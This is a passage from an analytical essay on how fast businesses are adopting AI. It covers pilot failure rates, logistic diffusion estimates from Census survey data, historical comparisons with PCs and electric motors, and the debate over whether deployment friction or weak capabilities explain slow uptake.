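Lowest: (0.25 × 40) + (0.75 × 0) = 10 percent of experiments

Highest: (0.25 × 100) + (0.75 × 40) = 55 percent of experiments

In the first case, a quarter of the companies moved exactly 40 percent of their experiments into production and the rest moved none. In the second, a quarter moved all of them and the rest moved just under 40 percent. The true average could be 25 percent, but it could also be 50 percent. The article's text gives the 40 percent threshold correctly, so the error is in the headline.

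The words "so far" also matter, because an experiment that began the week before the survey counts against a company as much as one it abandoned. Fifty-four percent of respondents expected to pass the 40 percent mark within three to six months. This is weak evidence that they did, since people who run AI programmes tend to be hopeful about them, but it suggests that they regarded many of their experiments as unfinished. Deloitte ran the survey in August and September 2025, so the answers were also a year old when the headline appeared.

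Deloitte surveyed only organisations that already had at least one working AI system in daily use, so by the simplest test, whether a company has got any AI working, their success rate was 100 percent. Leaving out companies whose pilots had all failed makes the results look better than they would in a broader sample.

Two thirds of respondents also said AI was already improving efficiency and productivity, 40 percent said it was reducing costs, and 20 percent said it was increasing revenue. The claim that 95 percent of organisations were getting "zero return" came only a month or two before this survey. The findings differ partly because Deloitte surveyed companies that were keener on AI, and partly because it counted benefits even if they never appeared in the companies' accounts.

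### Ordinary IT projects

Companies also abandoned many IT projects before generative AI. In a 1994 survey, the Standish Group, an IT research firm, reported that companies cancelled about 31 percent of software projects before completion and finished only about 16 percent on time and on budget. The AI projects in the S&P Global and Gartner figures had a higher abandonment rate, at about half. But about 84 percent of the software projects in the Standish survey were cancelled, late or over budget, a larger share than the 75 percent of organisations whose custom AI pilots did not succeed in the NANDA chart.

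Neither comparison is fair. Missing a budget is a much milder failure than abandoning a project, since a late and expensive payroll system still pays people. On the other hand, companies approve most software projects intending to finish them, whereas they run a proof of concept to decide whether to continue. Gartner put the cost of the larger generative AI deployments at $5 million to $20 million in 2024. A company that spends a small fraction of that on a trial and then stops may have made a good decision. Companies would therefore probably abandon more AI pilots than ordinary software projects even if AI were no harder to deploy.

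### A checklist for the next report

These five questions catch most of the problems:

- What is the denominator? A share of companies is not a share of projects, and a company that never ran a pilot cannot have failed one.
- What counts as failure? The project may have ended, missed a target, stayed in one department, or produced a benefit that nobody measured.
- How long did the projects have? Unfinished projects should form a separate group, especially at large companies.
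- Who answered? Conference audiences, clients and companies that already use AI differ from businesses in general, and a manager's estimate differs from a project record.
- Who paid for the research, and what do they sell? A sponsor that sells the remedy has a reason to stress the problem.

SnapLogic's *New Research Reveals 54% of Enterprises Have Abandoned Agentic AI Projects*, a press release from November 2026, reports a share of enterprises. As worded, the 54 percent could include an enterprise that ran twenty agent projects and dropped two. It can't show whether Gartner's forecast for 2027 is right, because that forecast concerns the share of projects. The release gives unclear business value as the reason for abandoning projects, so an enterprise may have abandoned an agent that worked well but was not worth the money. SnapLogic also sells software for connecting business systems, which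 companies often need before they can deploy agents.

### Failure rates as evidence of friction

A failed pilot is evidence of deployment friction only if something other than the AI's own limits stopped it. Gartner's four causes do not separate friction from those limits. Poor data and missing risk controls are mostly the company's problems, but unclear business value may just mean that the tool was not very useful, and high costs could reflect either friction or the AI's limits. A failure rate that combines all four causes therefore cannot show what share of failures friction caused.

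Challapally and colleagues write that neither regulation nor the quality of the models seems to explain why most companies get so little from AI, which would count against Yudkowsky's emphasis on regulation. But the evidence for dismissing either explanation is weak. Their appendix lists regulatory constraints among the factors they did not fully address, and their respondents rated concern about the quality of the AI's output as the second most common barrier, after unwillingness to adopt new tools.

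A company's pilot can fail while its staff carry on using AI. Challapally and colleagues interviewed a corporate lawyer whose firm had spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool. She found its summaries rigid and drafted with ChatGPT instead. The tool would count as a failure in their report, even though she was still using AI for drafting. Workers at more than 90 percent of the companies surveyed said they regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40 percent of companies had bought a subscription.

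Failure rates can also rise while deployment speeds up. Suppose a bank runs four pilots in one year and puts two into production. The next year pilots are cheaper, so it runs twenty and puts five into production. Its failure rate rises from 50 to 75 percent, but it deploys more than twice as many systems.

The reports are more useful for explaining why deployment takes time. Deloitte describes a typical pilot as a small team working for a few months with cleaned-up data, cut off from the company's other systems. Production requires connections to those systems, security reviews, compliance checks, monitoring and maintenance. Projects that companies expected to take three months can take 18 when these connections prove difficult. Much of this delay is friction in the strict sense, because a better model would not shorten a security review. Some of the delay comes from unusual cases that arise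 in production and that the AI handles badly.

Company size also seems to matter. In the NANDA interviews, the fastest mid-sized companies went from pilot to full implementation in about 90 days, while large companies took nine months or more. Both could buy the same models, which suggests that organisation accounts for much of the difference. However, large companies probably attempt bigger projects, and the 90-day figure covers only the best performers.

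Delays of 3 to 18 months are much shorter than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to take. If they were typical, friction would not delay the economic benefits of a new AI system for long. But these figures come mostly from projects that reached production, since abandoned projects have no completion time. Getting one tool into production is also a much smaller change than reorganising a company around it.

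Christiano expected the deployment lag to shrink as AI improved. A good test would follow the same kind of project, such as automating insurance claims, through several generations of models and record how many attempts reached production and how long they took. S&P Global's figures come closest to such a test. Contrary to Christiano's expectation, they show many more companies abandoning most of their projects in a year when the models were improving. But so many companies were new to generative AI that year that the figures largely compare different groups of projects.

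## How fast adoption has moved, and compared with what

The BTOS is a better guide to the speed of adoption than pilot failure rates, because the Census Bureau has followed a national sample of firms for three years. Whether those firms have adopted AI quickly depends on the measure of speed and the point of comparison.

### The diffusion curve

The share of potential users who have adopted a technology usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted such curves to the spread of hybrid seed across American farming districts. Griliches (1960) described adoption as starting slowly, growing fastest at about the halfway point and slowing again towards a final level. He found the same pattern for combines, corn pickers and balers.

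*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, reviews two main explanations for the shape of the adoption curve. One is that firms differ in size, skills and money, so a new technology becomes profitable for some earlier than for others. The other is that firms learn from each other, and many wait until a competitor has shown that the technology works.

The usual formula for the curve is the logistic:

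p = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

Here p is the share using the technology at time t, K is the ceiling that the share eventually approaches, a fixes the curve's position in time, and b is the speed. Rearranging gives a straight line:

ln(p / (K − p)) = a + bt

If everyone will eventually adopt, K is 1 and the left side becomes ln(p/(1−p)), the log-odds. At 20 percent adoption the odds are 1 to 4 and the log-odds are −1.39, and at 50 percent the log-odds are zero. On a logistic curve the log-odds rise by the same amount, b, every year, whether adoption is at 5 percent or 50. The yearly rise in percentage points is larger in the middle of the curve than at the ends.

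### The pace in the Census data

Under the BTOS's original wording, the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7 to about 10 percent between September 2023 and September 2025. Under the broader wording it rose from 17.3 to 24.6 percent in 322 days, according to Kent Applied's table of the series. The yearly change in log-odds was:

Original wording: (−2.20 − (−3.26)) ÷ 2 years ≈ 0.53 a year

Broader wording: (−1.12 − (−1.56)) ÷ 0.88 years ≈ 0.50 a year

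The pace was nearly the same. A speed of 0.5 means the odds of a firm using AI grow by about 65 percent a year.

Other measures of speed contradict each other. Adoption seems to have sped up when measured in percentage points, from about three a year to eight, but to have slowed when measured by relative growth, from 64 percent a year to 49. A logistic curve with a constant underlying speed produces both changes, so neither is good evidence that AI adoption is taking off or stalling.

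Calculating the rate directly from 3.7 percent in 2023 and 24.6 percent in 2026 would give 0.70 a year, but much of that increase came from the change in wording.

The pace varied within each period. Allen's figures imply that the original measure rose from about 5.7 to 9.6 percent in the year to September 2025, an increase of 0.56 in log-odds, compared with a little under 0.5 the year before. For the broader measure, the four six-wave averages up to October 4, 2026, centred twelve weeks apart, are 17.9, 18.9, 20.8 and 23.3 percent. The pace between them rose from 0.30 to 0.51 to 0.64 log-odds a year.

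That looks like a real acceleration, since a change this large is unlikely to be chance. But less than a year of data is too little to distinguish a lasting acceleration from a seasonal pattern, such as firms trying fewer new things over the winter.

Large companies, which employ more than half of the workforce, have moved faster. Willison's six-wave average for firms with 250 or more employees rose from around 30 percent in early 2026 to 40.7 percent in October, a pace of roughly 0.7 a year. At that pace, half of these firms would be using AI by spring 2027.

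### When half of firms would use AI

If the ceiling on adoption is 100 percent, half of firms will be using AI when the log-odds reach zero. The log-odds were −1.12 in early October 2026 and rising by 0.50 a year. At that rate, they would reach zero in about 2.2 years (1.12 ÷ 0.50), around the end of 2028.

A ceiling of 100 percent is a strong assumption, though, since a two-person roofing business may never have much use for AI. The table shows the curve fitted to the same two rates, 17.3 and 24.6 percent, with lower ceilings.

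| Ceiling | Fitted speed | Projected rate in October 2028 | When half of firms use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 47% | End of 2028 |
| 80% | 0.54 | 45% | Spring 2029 |
| 60% | 0.61 | 42% | End of 2029 |
| 40% | 0.84 | 36% | Never |

The curves stay close together for the next two years, even though they level off at very different adoption rates. Early data are a poor guide to an S-curve's ceiling, so the BTOS results cannot yet show whether AI will reach every firm or stop at 60 percent.

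The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports a survey of senior executives in seven countries, taken between May and July 2026, in which on net only 4 percent of firms expected to move from using no AI to using some within three years. An earlier survey of executives in four of those countries found that 69 percent of firms already used AI. Together these results suggest a ceiling between 70 and 80 percent of firms, at least under that survey's broad definition of AI. However, firms in most of the seven countries also forecast that they would use less generative AI than they do now, even though their use of it has been growing. Those forecasts may reflect how executives answer questions about the future more than what they plan to do.

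The ceiling can also move. *Incorporating Technological Change in Diffusion Models* (Knudson, 1991) found that a standard logistic curve fitted data on semi-dwarf wheat in the United States less well than a version that let the ceiling change, the technology improve and farmers stop using it. AI models change much faster than wheat varieties, so a ceiling estimated from what firms can do with AI in 2026 could soon be too low.

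With a 100 percent ceiling, sampling error shifts the projected date by about three months either way, but the choice of pace matters far more. At early 2026's pace of 0.30 a year, AI use would reach half of firms in mid-2030, while at the summer's pace of 0.64 it would do so by mid-2028. A recession, a large rise in prices or much better agents could push the date outside that range. The projection covers only whether firms use AI at all. Fink and colleagues note that S-curves often fit poorly once the measure includes how intensively each adopter uses a technology.

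### What firms expected of themselves

The BTOS asks firms about their expected AI use in six months. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a July 2026 working paper by Highfill and Samuels for the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, compares those answers with actual adoption from 2023 to 2026. They found that adoption at first went more slowly than firms expected, then briefly faster, and more recently about as expected.

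TechInformed, a trade publication, reports that in the third quarter of 2023 firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14 percent. In the last quarter of 2025, over 20 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Firms in professional services and finance still underestimated how much their own use would grow.

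The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that the forecasts came within two percentage points of actual use on average. That accuracy is not very impressive, because under the original wording the national rate rose only about 1.6 points in a typical six months. Always predicting no change would have been off by about that much. Accuracy also varied greatly between industries, so the average can hide large misses.

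Firms were better at predicting when the pace of adoption would change. Goldschlag, writing for the research organisation Economic Innovation Group, found that the share of firms expecting to use AI began to climb in August 2024, about six months before actual use sped up. In November 2025, under the broader wording, firms expected a rise of about four points in six months, which corresponds to a pace of roughly 0.5 a year. By mid-May, the share using AI had risen by 3.3 points.

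Later forecasts were, if anything, too low. Between December 2025 and early May 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau found that 20 to 23 percent of firms expected to use AI within six months. By October, actual use had passed 23 percent. Firms' early disappointment fits the idea that they underestimated the obstacles to deployment, but since then they have mostly used AI as soon as they said they would.

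Highfill and Samuels also compared the reasons firms gave for adopting AI in 2016–2018 with later data on their industries, to check whether early adopters got what they wanted. Productivity grew relatively faster in industries where firms had wanted to expand their range of products. Where firms had wanted to automate labour, labour's contribution to output growth did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The industry data were coarse, and these firms adopted AI well before ChatGPT, so the results provide little evidence about generative AI.

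### Computers, the internet and electric motors

The log-odds measure puts very different technologies on one scale. All the speeds in the table assume an adoption ceiling of 100 percent.

| Technology | What the figures count | Period | Rise | Change in log-odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in producing goods or services | US firms | 2023–2025 | 3.7% to about 10% | 0.53 |
| AI in any business function | US firms | 2025–2026 | 17.3% to 24.6% | 0.50 |
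| Generative AI at work | US workers | Nov. 2024–May 2026 | 31.0% to 45.2% | 0.41 |
| Computers at work | US workers | 1984–1997 | 24.6% to 49.8% | 0.09 |
| Internet, for any purpose | US population | about 1997–2002 | 20% to 60% | 0.36 |
| Social media | Adults | 2005–2010 | 5% to about 40% | 0.51 |
| Generative AI, by hours | US work hours | late 2024–mid-2026 | 4.1% to 6.3% | 0.30 |
| Electric motors | US factory horsepower | 1899–1929 | 4.8% to 82.3% | 0.15 |

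The closest comparison is between generative AI and computers at work. Bick and colleagues modelled their survey question about generative AI on one that the government's Current Population Survey had asked about computers since 1984. In their working paper, they reported that 27 percent of workers used generative AI for their job in 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, and that 25 percent used a computer in 1984, three years after the release of the IBM PC. They concluded that workers had taken up generative AI about as fast as the PC. In the published version, which has higher estimates for late 2024, they concluded that workers had taken up generative AI faster.

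Generative AI has since spread much faster than computers did. By Goldschlag's figures, the share of workers using computers took 13 years to rise from a quarter to a half, while the share using generative AI rose from 31 to 45 percent in 18 months. If both follow logistic curves with a ceiling of 100 percent, generative AI's growth rate is about 0.40 a year, nearly five times the 0.085 for computers. Many jobs in the 1990s had no use for a computer, and assuming a lower ceiling would narrow the gap, but even a ceiling of 60 percent raises the rate for computers only to 0.15.

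Comparisons by years since launch depend heavily on the start date. Bick and colleagues point out that three popular home computers went on sale in 1977, and counting from that year would make PC adoption look slower. They chose their dates partly by asking ChatGPT. The 1984 question also covered computers of any kind, so its 25 percent presumably includes people using terminals on older machines.

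Another difference is that a PC was expensive in 1984, whereas a worker can open a chatbot in a browser for free. Many people will try a free technology even if they gain little from it, so similar adoption rates don't mean similar benefits, as Bick and colleagues note.

Neither data source for the internet separates use at work from use at home. The internet opened to commercial traffic in 1995. About 20 percent of Americans used it for any purpose two years later, and 60 percent did after seven years. Generative AI had reached 62 percent of people surveyed by May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. Much of generative AI's lead over the PC also comes from use outside work, where 34 percent of adults used generative AI in 2024, compared with 5 percent who used a PC in 1984.

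Nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared, only about 10 percent of firms used AI in producing goods or services. That is lower than the 25 percent of workers who used computers three years after the IBM PC appeared, but the gap does not establish that AI has spread more slowly, because it compares firms with workers. A fair comparison would need the share of firms using PCs in production in 1984.

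Industrial machinery is a better comparison for AI in production. Goldschlag notes that a factory installed the first industrial robot in 1961, and 60 years later 12 percent of American manufacturing establishments used robots. By that standard, AI's 10 percent in three years is very fast, even though the BTOS also counts machine learning that firms adopted before ChatGPT.

Electric motors are the most common comparison. Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing* gives the horsepower of factory equipment by year. Dividing the motors' horsepower by the total gives 4.8 percent in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, 55 percent in 1919 and 82 percent in 1929. Goldschlag cites lower figures, 9 percent in 1909 and 53 percent in 1929. These match the series for motors that ran on purchased electricity, not on power the factory generated itself. Using that series makes electrification look a decade slower.

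Horsepower is a measure of depth because it reflects how much of a factory's work the motors could do. A factory with one small motor and a large steam engine would barely affect the motors' share of horsepower, but it would count fully in a survey of firms using electricity. The nearest equivalent for AI is the share of work hours it assists, which rose at about 0.30 a year. The motors' share of horsepower rose at 0.19 a year between 1899 and 1904, when it was at a similar level. By this measure, AI is spreading about one and a half times as fast as electric motors did, a much smaller lead than its lead in adoption rate.

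Even the horsepower figures miss part of the delay. *From Shafts to Wires*, by Devine (1983), explains that electricity saved factories some energy, but its greater benefit was to let them produce more with the same capital and labour. *Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* describes how this happened in three stages. Owners first used a large motor to turn the long shafts that a steam engine had turned. They then split the machines into groups, each with its own shorter shaft and smaller motor. Finally they removed the shafts and gave every machine its own motor, so they could rearrange the factory. The horsepower figures included motors that turned the old shafts, long before the owners had reorganised anything.

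### Adoption lags of 45 years

People who expect AI to spread slowly sometimes cite much longer lags. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 47 years after its invention. The published version (2010) put the average at 45 years.

This lag is the time from a technology's invention anywhere to its arrival in a particular country, and many of the countries studied were poor. Comin and Hobijn inferred it from the shape of each country's growth in use. Growth slows as the years since adoption pass, so a country where it is still slowing quickly probably adopted the technology recently. The lag does not measure how long a technology takes to spread through firms in a rich country that already has it, so it cannot be compared directly with the BTOS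 projection.

The average also obscures a steep decline in lags over time. Comin and Hobijn found that the lag between a technology's invention and its arrival shrank by 4.3 years for every decade later it was invented, though they noted that this trend could not go on forever. Fink and colleagues extended the work to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones. Their average lag is 41 years, but the lag is 49 years for electricity, 14 for PCs, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. An average dominated by railways, telegraphs and steamships is a poor guide to the lag for software that a company can buy online.

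### Adoption beside the progress of the models

Firms have taken up AI quickly by the standard of earlier technologies. Many people who call adoption slow are comparing it with how fast the models have improved. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) note in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that with general-purpose technologies, better capabilities and lower costs usually come before broad adoption, which in turn comes before measurable gains in productivity. Some gap between what models can do and what firms do with them is therefore normal and does not by itself show that friction is unusually strong.

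When the BTOS first asked about AI in September 2023, OpenAI's leading model was GPT-4. Willison first drew his version of the Apollo chart with GPT-5 in September 2025 and updated it with GPT-6 Astra in November 2026. Between the two charts, firms' odds of using AI grew by perhaps two thirds, if the pace held across the change in the survey's wording. Model names don't measure how much the models improved, but a company that took nine months to move a project from pilot to production could easily finish with a system built around an outdated model.

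Adoption and AI capability are measured in different units. The share of firms using AI cannot exceed 100 percent, so from 25 percent it can double only twice, while a model's speed or the length of the tasks it can complete may double many times. If capability keeps growing exponentially, adoption will eventually fall behind in a comparison of growth rates, however eager firms are to use AI.

A more useful comparison would measure time, such as the months between the release of a model that can handle insurance claims and the day half of insurers use it for them. The BTOS cannot provide this because firms that answer yes do not say which model they use. The adoption rate can also miss improvements at firms that already use AI. When a vendor replaces the model behind a subscription, thousands of companies get a more capable tool overnight, which was not possible with electric motors in factories,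 but the adoption rate does not change.

The BTOS can show whether better models have made firms adopt AI faster. The pace of adoption hardly changed between the two wordings, even though the models improved for two years. Better models may have made little difference to firms deciding whether to start using AI. Or they may have made a large difference that was offset because the firms still without AI were harder to persuade. The faster pace in summer 2026 slightly favours the second explanation, and another year at 0.64 or above would favour it much more.

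## Telling friction apart from weak products and lack of need

Most American firms still do not use AI, even though the models have improved a great deal since 2023. Deployment friction could explain this, but so could weak products or a lack of need. Three dental practices could all answer "no" to the BTOS for different reasons. One tried an AI note-taking tool and found too many mistakes. Another has little for AI to do because its staff spend nearly all day working on teeth. A third is waiting for a lawyer to approve the contract.

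Low adoption supports Yudkowsky's forecast only if friction causes it. If most firms have little work that suits AI, they would not use it even if every rule and approval requirement were removed.

### Signs of each cause

| Evidence | Weak product | Friction | Lack of need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | Firms try AI and give up because of errors | Firms like what they try but get stuck before routine use | Few firms try it |
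| Employees | They stop using it too | They use it without waiting for the firm | They have little to use it for |
| After a much better model | Use jumps | Use barely changes | Use barely changes, unless the model can do new kinds of work |
| After a rule or approval goes away | Use barely changes | Use jumps | Use barely changes |
| Firms doing the same work | Use is low at all of them | Use is higher where approvals are few and software is new | Use is low at all of them |

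These causes overlap. A roofing firm has little use for a chatbot but would have plenty for a robot that could lay tiles, so its lack of need depends on what AI can do. Some friction also exists only because the product is weak. If an AI gets one invoice in 50 wrong, a company has to set up a way to catch the errors, which may take months, but it could probably skip that step if the AI got only one in 100,000 wrong.

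### The reasons non-users give

In the first BTOS supplement, from the winter of 2023–24, 80.9 percent of the firms that did not expect to use AI within six months said AI was not applicable to their business. The next most common reason, at 7.3 percent, was not knowing what AI could do. At most 6.6 percent cited privacy and security, and few cited cost, lack of skills or regulation.

*How North Carolina Businesses Are Using AI* (Smith, 2026), published by the state's commerce department, reports the state's answers to the second supplement, from the winter of 2025–26. Among firms with no plans to use AI, 63 percent said it was not applicable, 22 percent cited lack of knowledge and 22 percent cited worries about privacy or security. Fewer said that the technology was not mature enough (13 percent), that it was too expensive (7 percent) or that they lacked skilled staff (6 percent). Firms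 could give several reasons. North Carolina's rates of current and planned AI use were within about a percentage point of the national rates, so its firms' reasons are probably fairly representative of the country's.

These answers appear to favour lack of need over the other two causes, but they miss much of the friction. The Bureau put the question only to businesses that were not planning to adopt AI, according to the North Carolina Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. A firm that has chosen a tool and is waiting for its security team does plan to use AI, so the Bureau would not have asked it about the delay.

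There may not be many such firms. Nationally, 17.9 percent of firms used AI and 21.6 percent planned to be using it within six months, a difference of less than four points. But another 22.2 percent did not know whether they would be using it, and they did not get the question either. Some of them may have been interested but stuck.

Other evidence suggests such firms exist. Nearly 40 percent of respondents to the 2024 Small Business Credit Survey used AI or planned to. *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses* (Sanchez-Moyano, Holmes and Simms, 2026) reports that many firms interested in AI described barriers, including policy and regulatory limits.

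### What "not applicable" can mean

The most common answer in both supplements, "not applicable", is compatible with lack of need, weak products and friction. A barber who ticks it may be right that the business has no need for AI. A builder could tick it after trying a chatbot in 2023 and finding it useless for pricing jobs, in which case the product was too weak. A third owner could tick it because they have never heard that AI can draft a quote. That is friction, because the AI could do the work and only the owner's lack of knowledge delays its use.

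The "not applicable" answer also seems to change more than a real lack of need would. In the first supplement's months, about 71 percent of US firms did not expect to be using AI six months later, and two years later 56 percent did not. The firms that left this group were presumably those with the most use for AI, so "not applicable" should have become more common among the firms that remained. Yet it fell from 81 percent nationally to 63 percent in North Carolina. The survey's broader wording, which let firms count uses such as advertising, probably explains part of the fall. The rest suggests that many owners had been judging a technology they did not know well.

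British data support the same conclusion. In the 2023 Management and Expectations Survey, half of a sample of 7,525 firms with at least ten employees said AI was not applicable to their business, compared with 65 percent for robotics and 8 percent for cloud computing. Only about 36 percent were using AI, had tested it, or considered it applicable but had not tried it, and the rest did not know. The ONS, the UK's statistical office, has since found that around 35 percent of firms of this size use AI. Many firms that did not see a use for AI in 2023 have very likely changed their minds, because otherwise nearly every firm that did see one would have had to adopt it.

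The answer still matters for how high adoption can go. In North Carolina, 56.4 percent of businesses had no plans to use AI, and 63 percent of those gave this answer, or about 36 percent of all businesses. If all these firms were right about themselves, and stayed right, adoption could never pass about 64 percent.

Individuals are a useful comparison because at home they need no approval and have no old company software to connect. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) asked American adults who do not use chatbots why they don't. Major reasons included lack of interest (60 percent), worry about their personal information (54 percent), distrust of the chatbots' accuracy (45 percent), and not knowing how to use them (29 percent). Much non-use would therefore probably remain even if firms removed all their internal obstacles. The comparison is loose, though, since people have less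 paperwork at home than at work.

Workers whose jobs suit AI seem to give very different reasons for not using it. Henseke cites a survey by Humlum and Vestergaard of 11 Danish occupations in which AI could do much of the work. Non-users most often mentioned a need for training, and employers' restrictions were another leading barrier. People are therefore more likely to describe friction where the use for AI is fairly obvious, whereas across the whole economy they mostly say they have no use for it.

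### Management practices and AI use in Britain

If friction matters, well-organised firms should adopt AI more readily than badly organised ones that could use it equally well. In *More than just plug and play*, Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this by matching firms' answers to the 2020 and 2023 Management and Expectations Surveys.

They gave each firm a management score between 0 and 1 for 2020, based on how it dealt with problems, tracked its performance, set targets, and trained and promoted staff. They then checked which firms used AI in 2023. Because the score came first, AI use in 2023 could not have caused it. They left out firms that had answered "not applicable", so the comparison excludes firms that saw no need for AI. That left 1,292 firms, about a third of which used AI.

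Firms with higher scores were more likely to use AI, even after the researchers accounted for productivity, size, age, industry and region. In September 2026 Coyle and colleagues presented slightly revised estimates, with a main coefficient of 0.275. The standard deviation of the score, a typical distance from the average, is 0.163. So a firm that much better managed than another was more likely to use AI by:

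0.275 × 0.163 ≈ 4.5 percentage points

That difference is noticeable but not large, given that about 33 percent of the firms used AI. Even with its other variables, the original model accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in which firms used AI. Low figures are common for yes-or-no outcomes, but management evidently does not explain most of the variation.

Tracking performance and setting targets had the clearest links to AI use. Coyle and colleagues suggest that these habits help departments agree on what an AI project is for and whether it is working. They also raise the possibility that firms that already monitor their staff closely want AI for more monitoring. Among firms with several sites, those that let only headquarters decide on new products were 5.6 percentage points less likely to use AI. Perhaps local teams are better at spotting a use for it, though the two groups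 of firms may differ in other ways.

The same scores did not predict the use of robots, specialised software or specialised equipment, and their link with cloud computing was less than half as strong as their link with AI. This makes it less likely that the score just picks out firms that are good at everything. But AI was much newer than the other technologies. Around 70 percent of firms already used cloud computing, and firms adopting a mature product can copy other firms or rely on the vendor, so the link between management and AI use could fade as AI matures.

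The study compares AI users with firms that had not tried AI, so it is evidence about which firms start using AI. The main analysis leaves out firms that had tested AI but not gone on to use it, and a weak product would show up most clearly among those firms. That group was slightly larger than the group of users, while the equivalent group for cloud computing was only about 7 percent as large. Some of these firms had presumably been disappointed, and others were still testing.

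### Remote work and later AI use

Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, looked for friction in firms' earlier technology choices, on the theory that adopting one technology leaves a firm with systems and skills that make the next one easier to adopt. A company that let its staff work from home in 2021 had to put its files online, tighten its security and hire people to run the new systems, all of which would also help it deploy generative AI.

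Technically minded firms probably like both remote work and AI, so simply comparing remote-friendly firms with others would prove little. Schubert instead used differences in how much pressure firms were under to offer remote work. Some had to offer it because they recruited in labour markets where competing employers were likely to do so. A second version of the test used long commutes, which make workers keener to work from home.

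The data covered nearly all online job advertisements in the United States. When such pressure raised the remote share of a firm's advertisements in 2021–22 by 10 percentage points, the share mentioning generative AI in 2023–24 rose by 0.4 points. The effect was 0.7 points across occupations within the same firm. These effects are small, and they measure what firms asked of new recruits, so they miss employees who simply started using a chatbot.

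Schubert also found that remote work led firms to hire more people with technical and managerial skills, and that firms with such people were more likely to use AI, given the same opportunity to do so. This is good evidence of friction, because every firm could buy the same AI.

However, the effect was much larger among firms that later ordered staff back to the office. Schubert reads these orders as a sign that remote work had gone badly at those firms, and suggests they turned to automation to compensate. If so, remote work increased their need for AI as well as making it easier to deploy. The study supports the claim that a firm's history affects how soon it adopts AI, but part of the effect comes from need.

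### The productivity J-curve

Friction can also delay the benefits after a firm has adopted AI. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argued in 2021 that firms adopting a technology with many uses must first pay to reorganise. Poquiz and Nguyen (2026), in *Why AI is not just ‘plug and play’ for businesses*, explain that productivity can therefore follow a J-shaped curve, falling at first and rising only later. According to Coyle and colleagues, McElheran and others have since argued that AI needs the same slow, expensive restructuring.

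An insurer might have 100 claims handlers who each settle 100 claims a month. For a year, ten of them redesign forms, clean up old records and train their colleagues to work with an AI system. The other 90 still settle 100 claims each, so the department's average drops to 90. The next year, the new process lets all 100 handlers settle 120 claims a month each. The redesign was an investment, much like a new building, but in the first year a count of settled claims shows only the drop in output.

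Someone who judged the project after six months would see a 10 percent fall in productivity and might blame the AI. Poor early results, including stalled pilots, are therefore not enough to tell whether the product is weak or the reorganisation is unfinished. People who believe in the J-curve have the same problem. Until productivity recovers, a J-curve looks the same as a failing project, so they can use the theory to excuse disappointing results for a long time.

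The Census data limit how far the J-curve can explain the results so far. About half of the firms using AI in the first supplement had changed nothing in order to use it, and in the second the share was nearly two thirds. These firms are not going through an expensive reorganisation, so the J-curve's dip can't account for any lack of gains among them. Firms have also reorganised less than they expected. In early 2024, 42 percent of those expecting to use AI soon planned to train staff for it and 38 percent planned new workflows. Two years later, only about 15 percent of users had trained staff, and about the same share had introduced new workflows. Perhaps firms that have yet to reorganise will still see larger gains, or perhaps many of them have found no use for AI that would justify the expense.

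### Patel's argument that diffusion lag is an excuse

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI and other subjects, thinks people blame friction for slow adoption when the cause is AI's own failings. One section of *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) is headed "Economic diffusion lag is cope for missing capabilities", where "cope" means a comforting excuse.

His argument starts from hiring. Companies hire people all the time, even though an employer can't be sure who will turn out to be good and a new employee needs months to learn the job. An AI with a human worker's abilities would be much easier to take on. It could read the company's files in minutes, and once one copy had proved itself, the company could run a thousand more. Firms would therefore buy such an AI quickly and on a large scale. Outside coding, they have not bought AI on anything like that scale, so he concludes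 that the AI on sale must be a poor substitute for a worker.

Patel also thought AI models lacked a human employee's ability to pick up skills at work. AI companies were training models in particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a spreadsheet. He thought no fixed set of skills could automate even a single job, because the tasks in a job differ from person to person and from day to day.

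Patel raised this point with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in a February 2026 interview. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, Amodei replied that an AI company still has to do a lot of selling, and that adoption is fast but not infinitely fast. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. It reached $9–10 billion in 2025 and rose by a few billion more in January 2026. Amodei guessed that the growth would start to level off during 2026.

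Amodei has an interest in people believing that his product works and that customers only need time to adopt it. But the revenue figures are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of either explanation. Customers would not have increased their spending tenfold on a product that was no use to them, and they could not have done so if friction were severe.

Narayanan and Kapoor gave a different answer in their account of diffusion, which predates Patel's essay. They hold that many of the limits lie outside the AI. If so, even an AI as good as an employee would face all of an organisation's existing bottlenecks.

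Patel's comparison with hiring also leaves out the legal arrangements that let employers take on a nurse or an accountant quickly. Licences, contracts and liability law already settle who may do the work and who pays for a mistake. Most of these arrangements would be missing for an equally able AI, and working them out could take years in medicine or law, though probably not in marketing.

It is still hard to dispute Patel's conclusion that the AI on sale in late 2025 was not a full substitute for an office worker, and neither Amodei nor Narayanan and Kapoor need to claim that it was. The disagreement is about partial substitutes. If an AI does 80 percent of a job, the company has to rearrange the other 20 percent, which takes time that a better AI would save. Patel's argument therefore supports Christiano's expectation that the lag will shrink as AI improves. It is much weaker against Yudkowsky's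 examples, in which the delay comes from a government permit.

### Comparing settings with little friction and a lot

If friction is the main reason firms do not use AI, people who can adopt it without asking permission and have no old systems to connect it to should use it much more than large regulated companies doing similar work.

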